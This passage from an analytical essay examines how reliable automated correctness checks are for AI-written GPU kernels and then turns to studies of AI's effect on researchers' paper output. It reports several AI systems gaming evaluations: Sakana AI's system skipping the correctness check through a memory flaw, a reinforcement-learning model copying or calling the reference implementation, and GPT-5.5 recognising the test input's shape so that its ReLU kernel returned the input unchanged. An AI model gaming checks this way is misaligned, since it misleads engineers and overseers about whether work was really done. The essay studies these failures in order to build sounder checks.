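Tests can also miss errors that depend on the number format. Engineers often run kernels on 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, but the benchmark task may specify only 32-bit ones. Above 2,048, the common 16-bit format cannot represent odd whole numbers. If a kernel adds up 4,096 ones, one at a time, and keeps the running total in this format, the total stays at 2,048 once it gets there, because 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. A better kernel reads 16-bit inputs but keeps the total in 32 bits. Tests that use only 32-bit inputs can't reveal the difference between the two kernels.

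A faulty kernel can also pass because the test inputs cover too narrow a range of values. By default, KernelBench draws its inputs from the standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them lie between −4 and 4. Shah and Shrestha describe a kernel that passed the usual check but returned NaN ("not a number", which marks an undefined result such as 0 divided by 0) when its inputs were around a million. They found the opposite fault far more often, where the input contains a NaN or an infinity and the reference passes it on, but the new kernel returns an ordinary number. Engineers rely on NaNs to notice that a training run has gone wrong, so a kernel that replaces them with plausible numbers can hide a serious failure.

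### The Sakana AI case

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that wrote GPU kernels and improved them over many generations. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks. The median speedup on those 186 was 1.52x, but a few operations ran at least 50 times faster. The company also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

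Within days, outsiders timed the kernels themselves and found that one kernel that Sakana AI had described as about 150 times faster than PyTorch was about three times slower. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had cheated the evaluation.

Sakana AI admitted that a memory flaw in its testing software had let its AI CUDA Engineer skip the correctness check for some kernels, as quoted in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company apologized, tightened the evaluation and promised a revised paper. Before publication, it had already discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, but finding and removing that loophole evidently wasn't enough to expose the memory flaw.

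In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues found that badly designed tasks had also inflated results. In a new run on 200 KernelBench tasks, the average speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when they left out the tasks with loopholes.

### Nine planted bugs

Two audits in 2026 examined the checks more systematically. In June, Sarkar built a stricter check and tried it on 24 kernels, 15 correct and nine with planted bugs. The bugs imitate mistakes that language models make when they turn a formula into code, such as leaving out a square root. The check generated 30 inputs for each kernel in each of two number formats, included awkward sizes, and compared the outputs with a reference that computes in 64 bits. It rejected all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added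 two kernels, one correct and one buggy, and got the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

Sarkar reports that a conventional check at one fixed shape passes all nine buggy kernels, but KernelBench's check should catch at least some of them. One bug drops a factor of ½ from GELU, a common neural network function, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, the buggy kernel returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84, and KernelBench's usual tolerance allows an error of less than 0.02. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the stricter check works than it is that KernelBench's check fails.

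The study is also small, and the same person chose the bugs and built the check. Sarkar says explicitly that the result does not measure how often any deployed model writes buggy kernels.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

In August, Shah and Shrestha started with AI-written kernels that another team's checker had accepted. The kernels came from a public dataset of 8,920 examples made for training kernel-writing models. Shah and Shrestha kept seven kinds of operation and removed some kernels, including those that had failed because of the software versions on their machine, which left 2,638. The dataset doesn't record correctness separately, so they counted a kernel as having passed if it had a recorded speedup.

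Their "contract-grade verifier" has twelve tests, ten of which apply to this set. Each test checks one property that a correct replacement should have. Some need no tolerance because the result is yes or no, such as whether the kernel gives identical outputs on repeated runs. The table lists five of the tests.

| What the kernel has to do | Share failing, where the test applies |
|---|---|
| Return NaN or infinity wherever the reference does | 34.2% |
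| Give correct values on varied and extreme inputs | 23.6% |
| Work at shapes other than the original one | 18.1% |
| Keep a 32-bit running total when inputs have 16 bits | 13.8% |
| Return identical outputs on five repeated runs | 4.9% |

Of the kernels, 62.1% violated at least one requirement, and 39.5% were broken in a way that would fail at any tolerance. Shah and Shrestha also ran their own copy of KernelBench's check on the same kernels, and 93.7% passed, including 1,487 that the verifier rejected. Only 14 kernels passed the verifier but failed the KernelBench check.

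The 39.5% figure depends heavily on one test, which checks whether a kernel propagates NaNs and infinities. Of the 1,043 kernels behind the figure, 868 failed this test, and without it the figure drops to 8.7%. Whether those kernels are wrong depends on what they are expected to do. On many GPUs, the usual instruction for max(x, 0) returns 0 when x is NaN, whereas the equivalent PyTorch function returns NaN. A programmer who uses the instruction may never have meant to support such inputs. Shah and Shrestha answer that each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module and should therefore behave as that module does. This is convincing for kernels that will be used in a training run. For a kernel that will only ever receive ordinary numbers, 8.7% is probably closer to the figure a user would care about, although it also leaves out kernels that return wrong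 values at untested shapes.

A checker that rejects this much may be too strict, so Shah and Shrestha tested their own verdicts. They first wrote 19 deliberately broken kernels and confirmed that the verifier rejected each one while passing a correct reference. They then ran four more tests.

- They ran the verifier on seven kernels of their own, whose correctness they had established separately. All seven passed, after the verifier had exposed a missing input check in one of them. Six of the seven had helped to set the tolerances, so only the seventh is an independent test of those.
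- They added errors of known size to correct kernels. Each tolerance they tested lay above the rounding error of a correct kernel and below the error of a wrong one, though in one case only just below.
- They compared their copy of KernelBench's check with the benchmark's own code on 1,030 kernels. The two agreed on 98.5%.
- They traced 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 broken outright and eight faulty in ways that depend on the tolerance, and set seven aside as out of scope.

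The hand check is the most informative because someone read the code, but its result is also the least favorable. Nearly a quarter of the disputed cases, seven in all, didn't belong in the count. The researchers drew the sample before applying some of their filters, which later removed at least one of the seven. Independent readers would still have made the check more persuasive.

The results also vary widely between sets of kernels. Only one of the 213 kernels that Shah and Shrestha audited from Sakana AI's archive gave wrong values on varied inputs. Every kernel failed at least one test in the raw count, mostly because the system had written them for 32-bit numbers only, and 20.2% still had faults after allowing for that. Neither this audit nor Sarkar's gives a general error rate for current models. The first set consists of training examples for seven kinds of operation, and its faults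 reflect both the models that wrote the kernels and the checker that selected them.

### Bugs and exploits

False passes come from bugs and exploits, which need different remedies. A bug is a mistake in a real attempt at the task, such as using the wrong fill value in softmax. The check misses it because nobody thought to test the case where it matters, and better inputs or tighter tolerances will usually expose it. An exploit gets a good score without doing the work, for example by skipping the computation, calling the library the kernel was supposed to replace, or distorting the timing.

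Better test inputs won't catch every exploit, because some exploits return correct answers. Code that only calls the reference library gives the right output for every shape and format but contains no new kernel. Catching this exploit requires rules about what the code may contain. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, warns that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes known ones, and recommends reading any code that scores unusually well.

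The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing a kernel's measured time with the minimum time the hardware would need, a check that doesn't depend on how the evaluation code judges the output. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU performs at most about 990 trillion such operations per second in a common 16-bit format, so the job needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, either it has skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong. The comparison catches impossible speeds but misses exaggerated speeds that are still within the hardware's limit.

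It isn't always clear from the code whether an error is a bug or an exploit. One kernel in Shah and Shrestha's audit had a recorded speedup of about four times because it returned the same piece of memory on every call, so a later result could overwrite an earlier one. A human programmer might do this by mistake, and a system that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will also tend to find it, whether or not it intends to cheat.

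### When the checker supplies the training reward

When a faulty kernel passes the checks in everyday use, someone has to spend time finding and fixing the error. This time is L in the break-even condition. If developers also use the checker to train a model, each false pass makes similar ones more likely.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, mostly on KernelBench tasks. An attempt that fails the correctness check scores 0. An attempt that passes scores

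0.3 + (reference time / kernel time).

A kernel that passes the correctness check scores 0.3 plus its speedup over the reference, and speed counts only if it passes. A correct kernel that runs as fast as the reference therefore scores 1.3, while an incorrect kernel that passes the check, skips most of the work and runs ten times as fast scores 10.3. An error in the check can thus add far more to the score than the 0.3 for being correct.

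Training then compares attempts at the same task. In the simpler of the two setups, the model makes 16 attempts, and the training procedure subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that attempt.

Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and the only one to score is a false pass. Whatever its score, the false pass gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26, even if it was a genuine attempt that was almost right. The model therefore learns mainly from the false pass. Baronio and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments with a small model that could rarely write a correct kernel. It often copied or called the reference implementation, and they explain that such attempts may be the only ones with a positive reward.

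A more capable model writes some correct kernels, but a single false pass can still outweigh them in training. Suppose that of 16 attempts, seven fail, eight produce correct kernels that match the reference's speed, and one is a false pass that runs ten times as fast. The mean score is (8 × 1.3 + 10.3)/16, or about 1.29. The correct kernels each score 1.3, so their advantage is almost zero, while the false pass has an advantage of about 3.7. Training still pushes the model away from outright failures, but it barely encourages correct kernels.

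Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On tasks that combined several operations, the stronger model rewrote the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions. This rule blocks a class of exploits, but it doesn't catch unintentional bugs. A kernel that fails only at untested shapes gets the same reward as a correct one of equal speed, and it gets more if leaving out the code for awkward sizes makes it slightly faster.

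Faulty kernels that pass the checks can also pass their errors on to models trained on them. The kernels that Shah and Shrestha audited come from a dataset for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. A model trained on that dataset would learn from the faulty kernels along with the good ones.

### Were kernels ever verifiable?

A defender of the verifiability account can reply that a task was never verifiable if wrong answers pass its check so easily, so GPU kernels aren't a counterexample. Wei's "low noise" condition supports this reply, but Karpathy's "rewardable" condition doesn't.

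The reply is right about the checks people used in 2025 but wrong about the task. Sarkar's check and the contract-grade verifier also work without a person judging each kernel. Both are far from perfect, but they show that much better checking was possible all along, though it required someone to write the tests and took some extra computing time. A check is easy to set up when a reference implementation already exists, but making it sound requires deciding which shapes, formats and special values matter, choosing a tolerance for each operation, and protecting the evaluation code itself.

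The reply also weakens the account. Anyone who ranked tasks by checkability in early 2025 would probably have put kernels near the top, as Ouyang and colleagues' description of the benchmark suggests. Baronio and colleagues chose kernels for reinforcement learning partly because correctness and speed could be used as verifiable rewards. If it takes thousands of faulty AI results to show that a task isn't verifiable, people can't use the account to predict where AI will help. And if the defender excuses the failures because the checks were unsound, then real gains by models trained against those checks can't count as clear evidence for the account either.

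### Measuring a checker separately from the AI

The reply avoids circularity only if one can measure a checker's soundness without looking at how well AI does the task. Two rates are enough to start with: the miss rate m, which is the share of wrong kernels that the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate f, which is the share of correct kernels that it rejects. If a share w of all submitted kernels is wrong, then the share of wrong kernels among the accepted ones is

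wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − f)).

Suppose that a checker misses 10% of wrong kernels and never rejects a correct one. If 20% of the submissions are wrong, about 2% of the accepted kernels will be wrong. If 80% of the submissions are wrong, the same checker will accept a set of kernels of which about 29% are wrong. A figure such as 39.5% therefore isn't enough alone to judge how sound a checker is, because it also depends on the skill of whoever wrote the kernels. In the break-even condition, the share of false passes q equals w × m, where w describes the AI and m describes the checker.

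To estimate m without using AI, one can plant bugs in kernels written by human experts and count how many the checker accepts. Counting how many of the unaltered kernels it rejects gives f. Shah and Shrestha cite a companion paper in which Sarkar did something similar on a larger scale. Tightening the tolerances to suit each operation and number format raised detection of planted bugs from 73.2% to 82.4% of 2,467 cases, so the miss rate fell from about 27% to 18%. False rejections rose from none to 20 of 1,882.

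Some weaknesses can be found from the reference implementation alone, before any model attempts the task. For example, METR's filters remove tasks whose outputs all lie within the tolerance of zero, because a kernel that returns only zeros would pass.

Tests with planted bugs probably underestimate the miss rate of a checker that AI systems will optimize against, because the systems search for whatever the checker misses, including faults that nobody thought to plant. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* addresses this with a second, hidden score. Agents improve kernels and other programs against a score they can see, and the researchers then evaluate the programs on separate tasks that the agents can't see. If the visible score rises and the hidden one doesn't, the visible score is unsound under that amount of optimization. Although this test involves AI, it compares two scores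 for the same programs, so it can show that a checker is unsound even where the AI does well, or sound even where the AI does badly.

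## How much speed remains in AI-written kernels after stricter checks?

In kernel work, "speedup" can mean how much faster the new kernel runs or how much less time an engineer spends producing it. Neither determines the other. An AI can take ten minutes to write a kernel that runs slower than the one it was meant to replace, and an engineer can spend a week building tests for an agent that then finds a kernel twice as fast.

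Most studies measure only the kernel. In a 2024 METR test, for example, two AI models wrote faster kernels than all nine human experts who tried the same task. That result doesn't show how much time an engineer would have saved by using either model.

### A fairer baseline

A slow reference implementation can inflate a kernel's speedup even when the kernel is correct. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed the reference as well as the correctness check. Recent Nvidia GPUs have circuits for multiplying matrices, and PyTorch can send 32-bit multiplications through them in a slightly less precise format called TF32. One line of code turns this on, but the standard KernelBench setup leaves it off, so a kernel that merely used those circuits looked much faster than PyTorch. Turning TF32 on made the reference more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

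The stricter correctness check uses hidden inputs. The setup that Zhang, Yu and colleagues examined draws test values between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 exploited this on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its kernel recognized the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged, for a recorded 374-fold speedup. The stricter check also multiplies the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and a kernel has to be correct every time. It doesn't vary the shapes, because the researchers regard writing a kernel for one shape as legitimate optimization. Kernels with bugs that appear only at awkward sizes can therefore still pass.

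Seven models each wrote five kernels per problem without being able to run them, and only the fastest correct one counted. GPT-5.5 did best, but its geometric mean speedup, an average in which a doubling and a halving cancel out, fell from 1.43 under the usual protocol to 0.88 under the stricter one. At 0.88, its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch on average. They still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, compared with 40% to 51% for the other six models.

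The average understates what a careful user could gain, because they can keep PyTorch wherever the new kernel is slower. Suppose half of the kernels have a speedup of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The geometric mean is about 0.87, but it rises to about 1.22 if the user picks the faster program each time.

The slow reference accounted for more of the lost speedup than wrong kernels did, so even a perfect correctness check would have left much of the false speedup in place. On short sequences of operations, the TF32 reference alone cut GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden inputs cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 reference then lowered it to 0.90.

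These figures also depend on the number format. In BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the matrix circuits by default, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on the short sequences. But the PyTorch reference runs operations one at a time, and PyTorch's own compiler, which merges operations automatically, would have been harder to beat. Speed scores also leave out memory use. 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more peak memory than PyTorch did, which can make a faster kernel unusable on a GPU that is nearly full.

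### What agents gain from running their code

The models in that study wrote their kernels without being able to run them and fix errors. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with agents that can run a kernel, read the errors and revise it. The benchmark has 210 operations, each with a 30-minute limit. The table shows the results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on an Nvidia A100.

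| Method | Correct kernels | Mean speedup of the correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt without feedback | 41% | 0.70 |
| Five attempts without feedback | 57% | 0.68 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 87% | 0.78 |
| AKO4all, an agent specialized in kernels | 83% | 0.97 |

This is close to an experiment that isolates the use route, because the model and tasks stay the same and only some of the systems can run code. The agents wrote far more correct kernels, as the verifiability account predicts, but gained much less in speed. The speed averages are hard to compare, though, because each covers only the operations that the method got right. AKO4all nearly matched the reference's speed by continuing to optimize after it had a correct kernel. It ran for 83 hours in total, compared with 33 for Claude Code, and used 3.4 times as many tokens.

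Access to error messages may not be the main reason for the agents' success. When Opus 4.6 received them in a fixed sequence of revisions, it got about 60% of the operations right, barely more than with five independent attempts. On the operations where both methods failed, its successive revisions were 88% similar, which suggests it kept patching one faulty idea. Claude Code could choose what to try and test, but several other parts of its setup also differed.

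The existing code also limits the gain. Claude Code wrote correct replacements for 94% of the routines from cuBLAS, Nvidia's own tuned library, but they ran only about half as fast as the originals. For kernels from vLLM, a program for serving language models, it was correct on 68% and matched the original speed. Checkability doesn't explain why the cuBLAS replacements were slower relative to the originals even though they were correct more often. Experts had left less room for improvement in cuBLAS.

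Sakana AI's revised benchmark, robust-kbench, shows that real speedups can survive stricter checks. Lange and colleagues test each kernel in several settings and include the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a network. Their system, which revises kernels over many rounds, produced kernels that ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller speedups in the backward pass. Each kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs. But the system optimized speed for a single input shape. On other shapes, its kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage over PyTorch, while its kernel for a block of an image-recognition network kept its lead.

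### How a correct kernel loses its speed

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied this kind of loss in 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. Three models revised kernels over 10 to 15 rounds, and a new version replaced the old one only if it scored better on a few configurations (settings such as input size). Gallego then ran each final kernel on a held-out configuration, which was not used in the search. On the configurations used in the search, 53 kernels were at least 5% faster than their starting points, but 16 of them (30%) did not keep that gain on the held-out one. Only two of the 16 gave wrong results. The other 14 were correct, but ten of them ran slower than their starting points.

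The simplest cause is a special case in the code. In one task, every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2 and left a general path for everything else. The kernel was 8.14 times as fast as its starting point at degree 2 but 0.90 times as fast at degree 3. Both paths return the right answer, so no correctness test would catch the slowdown at degree 3.

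A kernel can also lose its speed without any special case. Another Opus kernel sped up a subroutine by giving each thread small lookup tables. Each thread needed three copies of the subroutine in the measured mode but fifteen in the held-out mode, so the tables no longer fit into registers, the GPU's fastest storage, and the speedup fell from 2.10 to 0.34. A Gemini kernel was fast when the inputs were spread evenly over a set of buckets, but when most of them went to a few buckets, threads had to wait for one another and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02.

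Two of the 16 losses were harmless, because the starting kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration. Whether the other kernels are defective depends on how people use them. A kernel tuned to one size works well for a company that always runs the operation at that size, but Gallego asked for kernels that handle any setting.

The 30% figure is rough because it comes from one Apple chip and one search per model and task. It also misses some special-casing, because three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration and some models wrote a fast path for it, which counted as success. In one of these tasks, GPT-5.5's speedup on the held-out configuration was 2.31 when the description revealed it and 0.68 when it didn't.

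### From single kernels to whole models

Even a kernel that keeps its speed may hardly affect the program around it. If an operation takes up a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If an operation takes 20% of a program's running time, making it six times as fast makes the whole program 1.2 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast kernel would make it only 1.25 times as fast. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs using automatic scores, made a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took only about 5% of training time.

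*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents' kernels against those in production software, first one module at a time and then inside 11 complete models. Four of the agents reached mean speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on separate modules. Inside the complete models, the agents' mean speedups were between 0.96x and 1.25x. The largest gain was 2.2x, on an object detection model that spent most of its running time in the rewritten kernels. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

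Those results exclude kernels that broke the models. When Oliaro and colleagues first inserted each agent's winning kernels unchanged, only 22 of 110 attempts ran correctly. Most of the failures they could explain came from conflicts with PyTorch's compiler or from input shapes that the separate tests had not covered. Of 71 winning kernels for whole layers, 26 gave wrong results only when the agent's own smaller kernels ran inside them.

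The separate tests also ranked the agents wrongly. Claude Code did at least as well on them as KDA, which runs the same Claude model in a system that plans and reviews its work. But KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models once its faulty ones were dropped, while Claude Code's worked in only six.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports even weaker results. Its tasks came from records of real use on fleets with more than 10,000 accelerators, and none of the six coding agents tested matched the speed of the kernels already deployed there. The two studies used different chips, tasks and agents, so we can't tell from them how often AI can beat production kernels. One remedy is to test kernels inside the complete model. The system in *LLM4LLM* (2026) accepts a kernel only after validating it in the software that will run it, and it achieved end-to-end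 gains on two GPU platforms.

### Proofs instead of sampled tests

All of these checks run a kernel on a sample of inputs. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, have AI agents prove that a kernel is correct for every possible input value, and use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify each step. Before any kernel arrives, human experts define in Lean how a GPU behaves and what each operation does, and they compare the definitions with real hardware. A fixed translator then expresses each new kernel in terms of those definitions. The proof has three parts:

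1. Between two synchronization points, no thread writes to data that another thread reads or writes.
2. An agent reorganizes the kernel into segments and loops, and proves that the reorganized version behaves identically.
3. Agents prove, segment by segment, that this version computes the same function as the PyTorch reference.

If an agent makes a mistake, Lean rejects the proof, so the mistake can't produce a false theorem about the kernel.

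The first part catches errors that tests easily miss. In one example, a kernel lacks the instruction that makes threads wait before they overwrite shared data. On a given GPU, the threads may run in a harmless order every time, so the kernel can pass every test even though nothing guarantees that order.

The finished theorem covers all inputs of the declared shapes and formats, except those that contain NaN or infinity. For each input it covers, the kernel finishes without a fault and returns exactly what the reference returns, if both use exact arithmetic. There is no tolerance to exploit, so a kernel that returns 0 where the answer is 0.001 can't be proved correct. But the theorem doesn't account for rounding and overflow on real GPUs. A kernel whose 16-bit running total gets stuck at 2,048 is correct in exact arithmetic, so someone still has to catch that bug by testing. The theorem also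 doesn't rule out writes beyond the memory allotted to the kernel. LARK doesn't accept kernels that use certain advanced features, including the asynchronous operations in Nvidia's own batched matrix multiplication.

Within these limits, LARK works well. With the model GLM 5.3, it verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels written in PTX, a low-level Nvidia language. With Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five kernels that combine operations. It rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had deliberately put an error. It verified nine of ten kernels from open-source libraries, though the researchers had slightly changed the behavior of most of them to fit the system. It rejected the tenth because two threads could access the same data, a flaw that does no harm in practice because the program discards the value.

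The PTX versions of the proved kernels were also fast, beating the best vendor library on 11 of the 14 tasks that had one, with a mean speedup of 1.46. But the inputs were small, so the results might differ on large workloads.

### What a sound checker costs

Kernel work doesn't contradict the view that checkability explains AI speedups, as long as checkability means that the results of a check are reliable. Agents that could run their code wrote many more correct kernels. Much of the speedup that disappeared under stricter checks had come from comparing kernels with a slow reference, testing too narrow a range of values or too few configurations, or testing kernels outside the program that uses them. A quick automatic check is therefore poor evidence that a task is checkable unless someone has also ruled out all of these problems.

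The effect on engineers' time is much less certain. Three of the agents in FastKernels ran for a median of 6 to 12 hours per operation, but nobody has to watch them, so their running time can't be converted into hours of an engineer's work. Google said that AlphaEvolve had replaced weeks of expert work on kernels with days of automated experiments, which suggests a large saving, but this is a company's description and not a controlled comparison.

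A sound checker is itself a cost. Proving a kernel with GLM 5.3 cost Zhang, Nie and colleagues about $73 per success, including the money spent on failed attempts, or roughly 15 times what Sakana AI's system spent on writing one. People also have to build the checker, which can be added to the break-even condition. Suppose that building it takes B hours and that a team uses it for n kernels. Each false pass it catches saves the L hours of later repair, but the engineer then has to spend H hours writing that kernel by hand. If a share q of all kernels would otherwise have been false passes, the checker pays for itself when

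n > B / (q(L − H)).

For instance, suppose a checker takes 60 hours to build, writing a kernel by hand takes 16 hours, and repairing a false pass takes 40 hours. If 10% of the kernels would have been false passes, the checker saves 2.4 hours per kernel and makes up its build time after 25 kernels. A company that rewrites hundreds of kernels for each new chip would easily recover that time, while a team that needs three would do better to review them by hand. Published checkers reduce B, and both Zhang, Yu and colleagues and Oliaro and colleagues have released their code, but each team still has to add the shapes and surrounding software it uses.

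## How much has AI raised researchers' paper output?

The best-known study of the question estimated that researchers who took up AI posted between 36% and 60% more papers. But if AI mainly speeds up work that is easy to check, papers should be among the last things to benefit, because no program can check a paper the way a reference implementation checks a kernel. Most of the evidence counts papers rather than timing researchers, so even a solid estimate of the extra papers wouldn't show how much faster the writing went.

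### The estimate from 2.1 million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

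Authors rarely say whether they used AI, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the wording of abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. From those frequencies, they could estimate roughly what share of any later abstract looked AI-written. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if this estimate was above a threshold. The method misses authors who heavily rework AI text, and it doesn't show which coauthor used AI.

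Kusumegi and colleagues counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first flagged paper onward. They compared the change in each adopter's monthly output after that date with the change among similar authors who had no flagged papers. Because each author serves as their own baseline, people who always publish a lot don't inflate the result. Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

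None of these figures covers machine learning. The study excluded it and the other core AI subfields, including computer vision and computational linguistics, to keep the general boom in AI research out of the estimate.

The rise was larger for authors who probably find it harder to write in English, which Kusumegi and colleagues guessed from names and institutions. For authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, the estimates were 43.0% on arXiv and about 89% on each of the other two sites. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, they ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. One would expect this pattern if AI saves time on writing prose, but the groups may also differ in how they use AI for other work.

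### Complex prose as a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether a paper's writing style still indicates its quality. They measured the writing's complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, reversed so that longer sentences and words with more syllables score higher. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

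More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, with reviewers' scores as the measure of quality.

The finding concerns how quality varies with writing complexity within each group, so it doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. AI-assisted abstracts were more complex overall, so the most complex ones in that group may come from papers where AI did most of the writing, perhaps because the researchers had put little work into them. The finding still matters for checkability, because careful, elaborate prose is now a less reliable sign of careful research, and reviewers who still rely on it will wrongly pass more papers.

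### How a useless detector can find a rise

In May 2026, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet challenged the output estimates in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. They showed that dating an author's adoption of AI by their first paper flagged for AI use produces an apparent rise in output even if AI has no effect and nobody's productivity is changing.

Suppose, for example, that 100 authors each post either two papers or none in any month, with equal probability, so that they average one. A useless detector flags each paper with a 20% probability, whoever wrote it. In a typical month, 50 authors post nothing and so get no flag. Of the 50 who post two papers, 32 (64%, or 0.8 × 0.8) also get no flag. The 82 authors without a flag have therefore posted 64 papers, or 0.78 each.

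The month before an author's first flag has no flag, so output in that month averages 0.78. Later months may or may not have a flag, and output in them averages 1. The study would therefore show a 28% rise (1/0.78 − 1) even though no author has changed. Comparing adopters with non-adopters doesn't remove this false rise, because non-adopters never have a flag. Once flagging starts, they average 0.78 throughout and show no rise to subtract.

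If monthly output varies at random around an average μ (technically, if it follows a Poisson distribution) and the detector flags a share p of papers, the month before the first flag averages μ(1 − p). The false rise is then

1/(1 − p) − 1,

which is 25% when p is 0.2 and 11% when p is 0.1. A perfect detector would not remove it, because the trouble comes from the dating rule. Authors whose output really is growing add a further bias, since they give the detector more papers to flag, but the artifact appears without them.

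Renault and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors in which AI had no effect. The usual statistical test wrongly showed a positive effect in 99.8% of them, compared with 4.9% when adoption dates were assigned at random. They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis from public records, replacing the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI. The table converts their average estimates into percentages.

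| What triggered a flag | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The AI detector, as in the original study | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Chance, for 10% of papers | 17% |
| Chance, for 20% of papers | 36% |
| Chance, for 30% of papers | 55% |
| The AI detector, applied to 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT | 12% |

Authors who started using the word "data" seem to have increased their output as much as those who adopted AI. Renault and colleagues argue that the original chart would look much the same whether or not AI affected output. They don't conclude that AI has no effect.

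### What remains after the correction

The original team replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), accepting that the artifact is real but disputing its size. The false rise depends on the share of papers flagged, and their detector flagged 14.7% at the usual threshold, so the fair comparison is with papers flagged at random at the same rate. Adopters' output was still about 13% higher than this benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 18%.

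The critics' numbers give about the same answer. When the critics flagged papers at random, they found a rise of 17% at a rate of 10% and 36% at a rate of 20%, so a rate of 14.7% should give about 26%. Their replication with the real detector gave 43%. Dividing 1.43 by 1.26 gives 1.13, which leaves a rise of 13%. This is only a rough check, because the two teams trained their detectors on different text and may not have flagged the same share of papers. Still, it suggests that the artifact accounts for more than half of the rise, but not all.

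Kusumegi and colleagues also tried designs in which the dating rule can't create a rise. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared those adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. In another, they added to the comparison group authors who adopted AI later. These authors go through the same dip and recovery, so the artifact cancels out.

| Design | Rise at the usual threshold | Rise at a stricter threshold |
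|---|---|---|
| Excess over random flags at the same rate | 13% | 20% |
| First half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| Comparison group with future adopters | 7% | – |

Neither the before-and-after comparison nor the comparison with future adopters showed a rise when applied to the years before ChatGPT. The researchers also found that authors whose abstracts looked more AI-written in one quarter posted more papers in the next, again only after ChatGPT's release.

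Each design has a weakness. The before-and-after comparison has no control group, so its result includes any general growth in submissions between 2022 and 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues call the 7% a lower bound because future adopters may also gain from AI once they start using it. But it is a lower bound on the association between AI use and output, not on AI's causal effect. If people turned to AI when they had several papers to finish, the figure would be positive even if AI saved them no time. According to the reply, it establishes a positive association but not its exact size or cause.

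### Journal articles in the social sciences

Preprints aren't peer reviewed, so a rise in them might consist of papers no journal would accept. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) counted peer-reviewed articles instead in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, which was first posted in October 2025 and has since been extended. They followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025.

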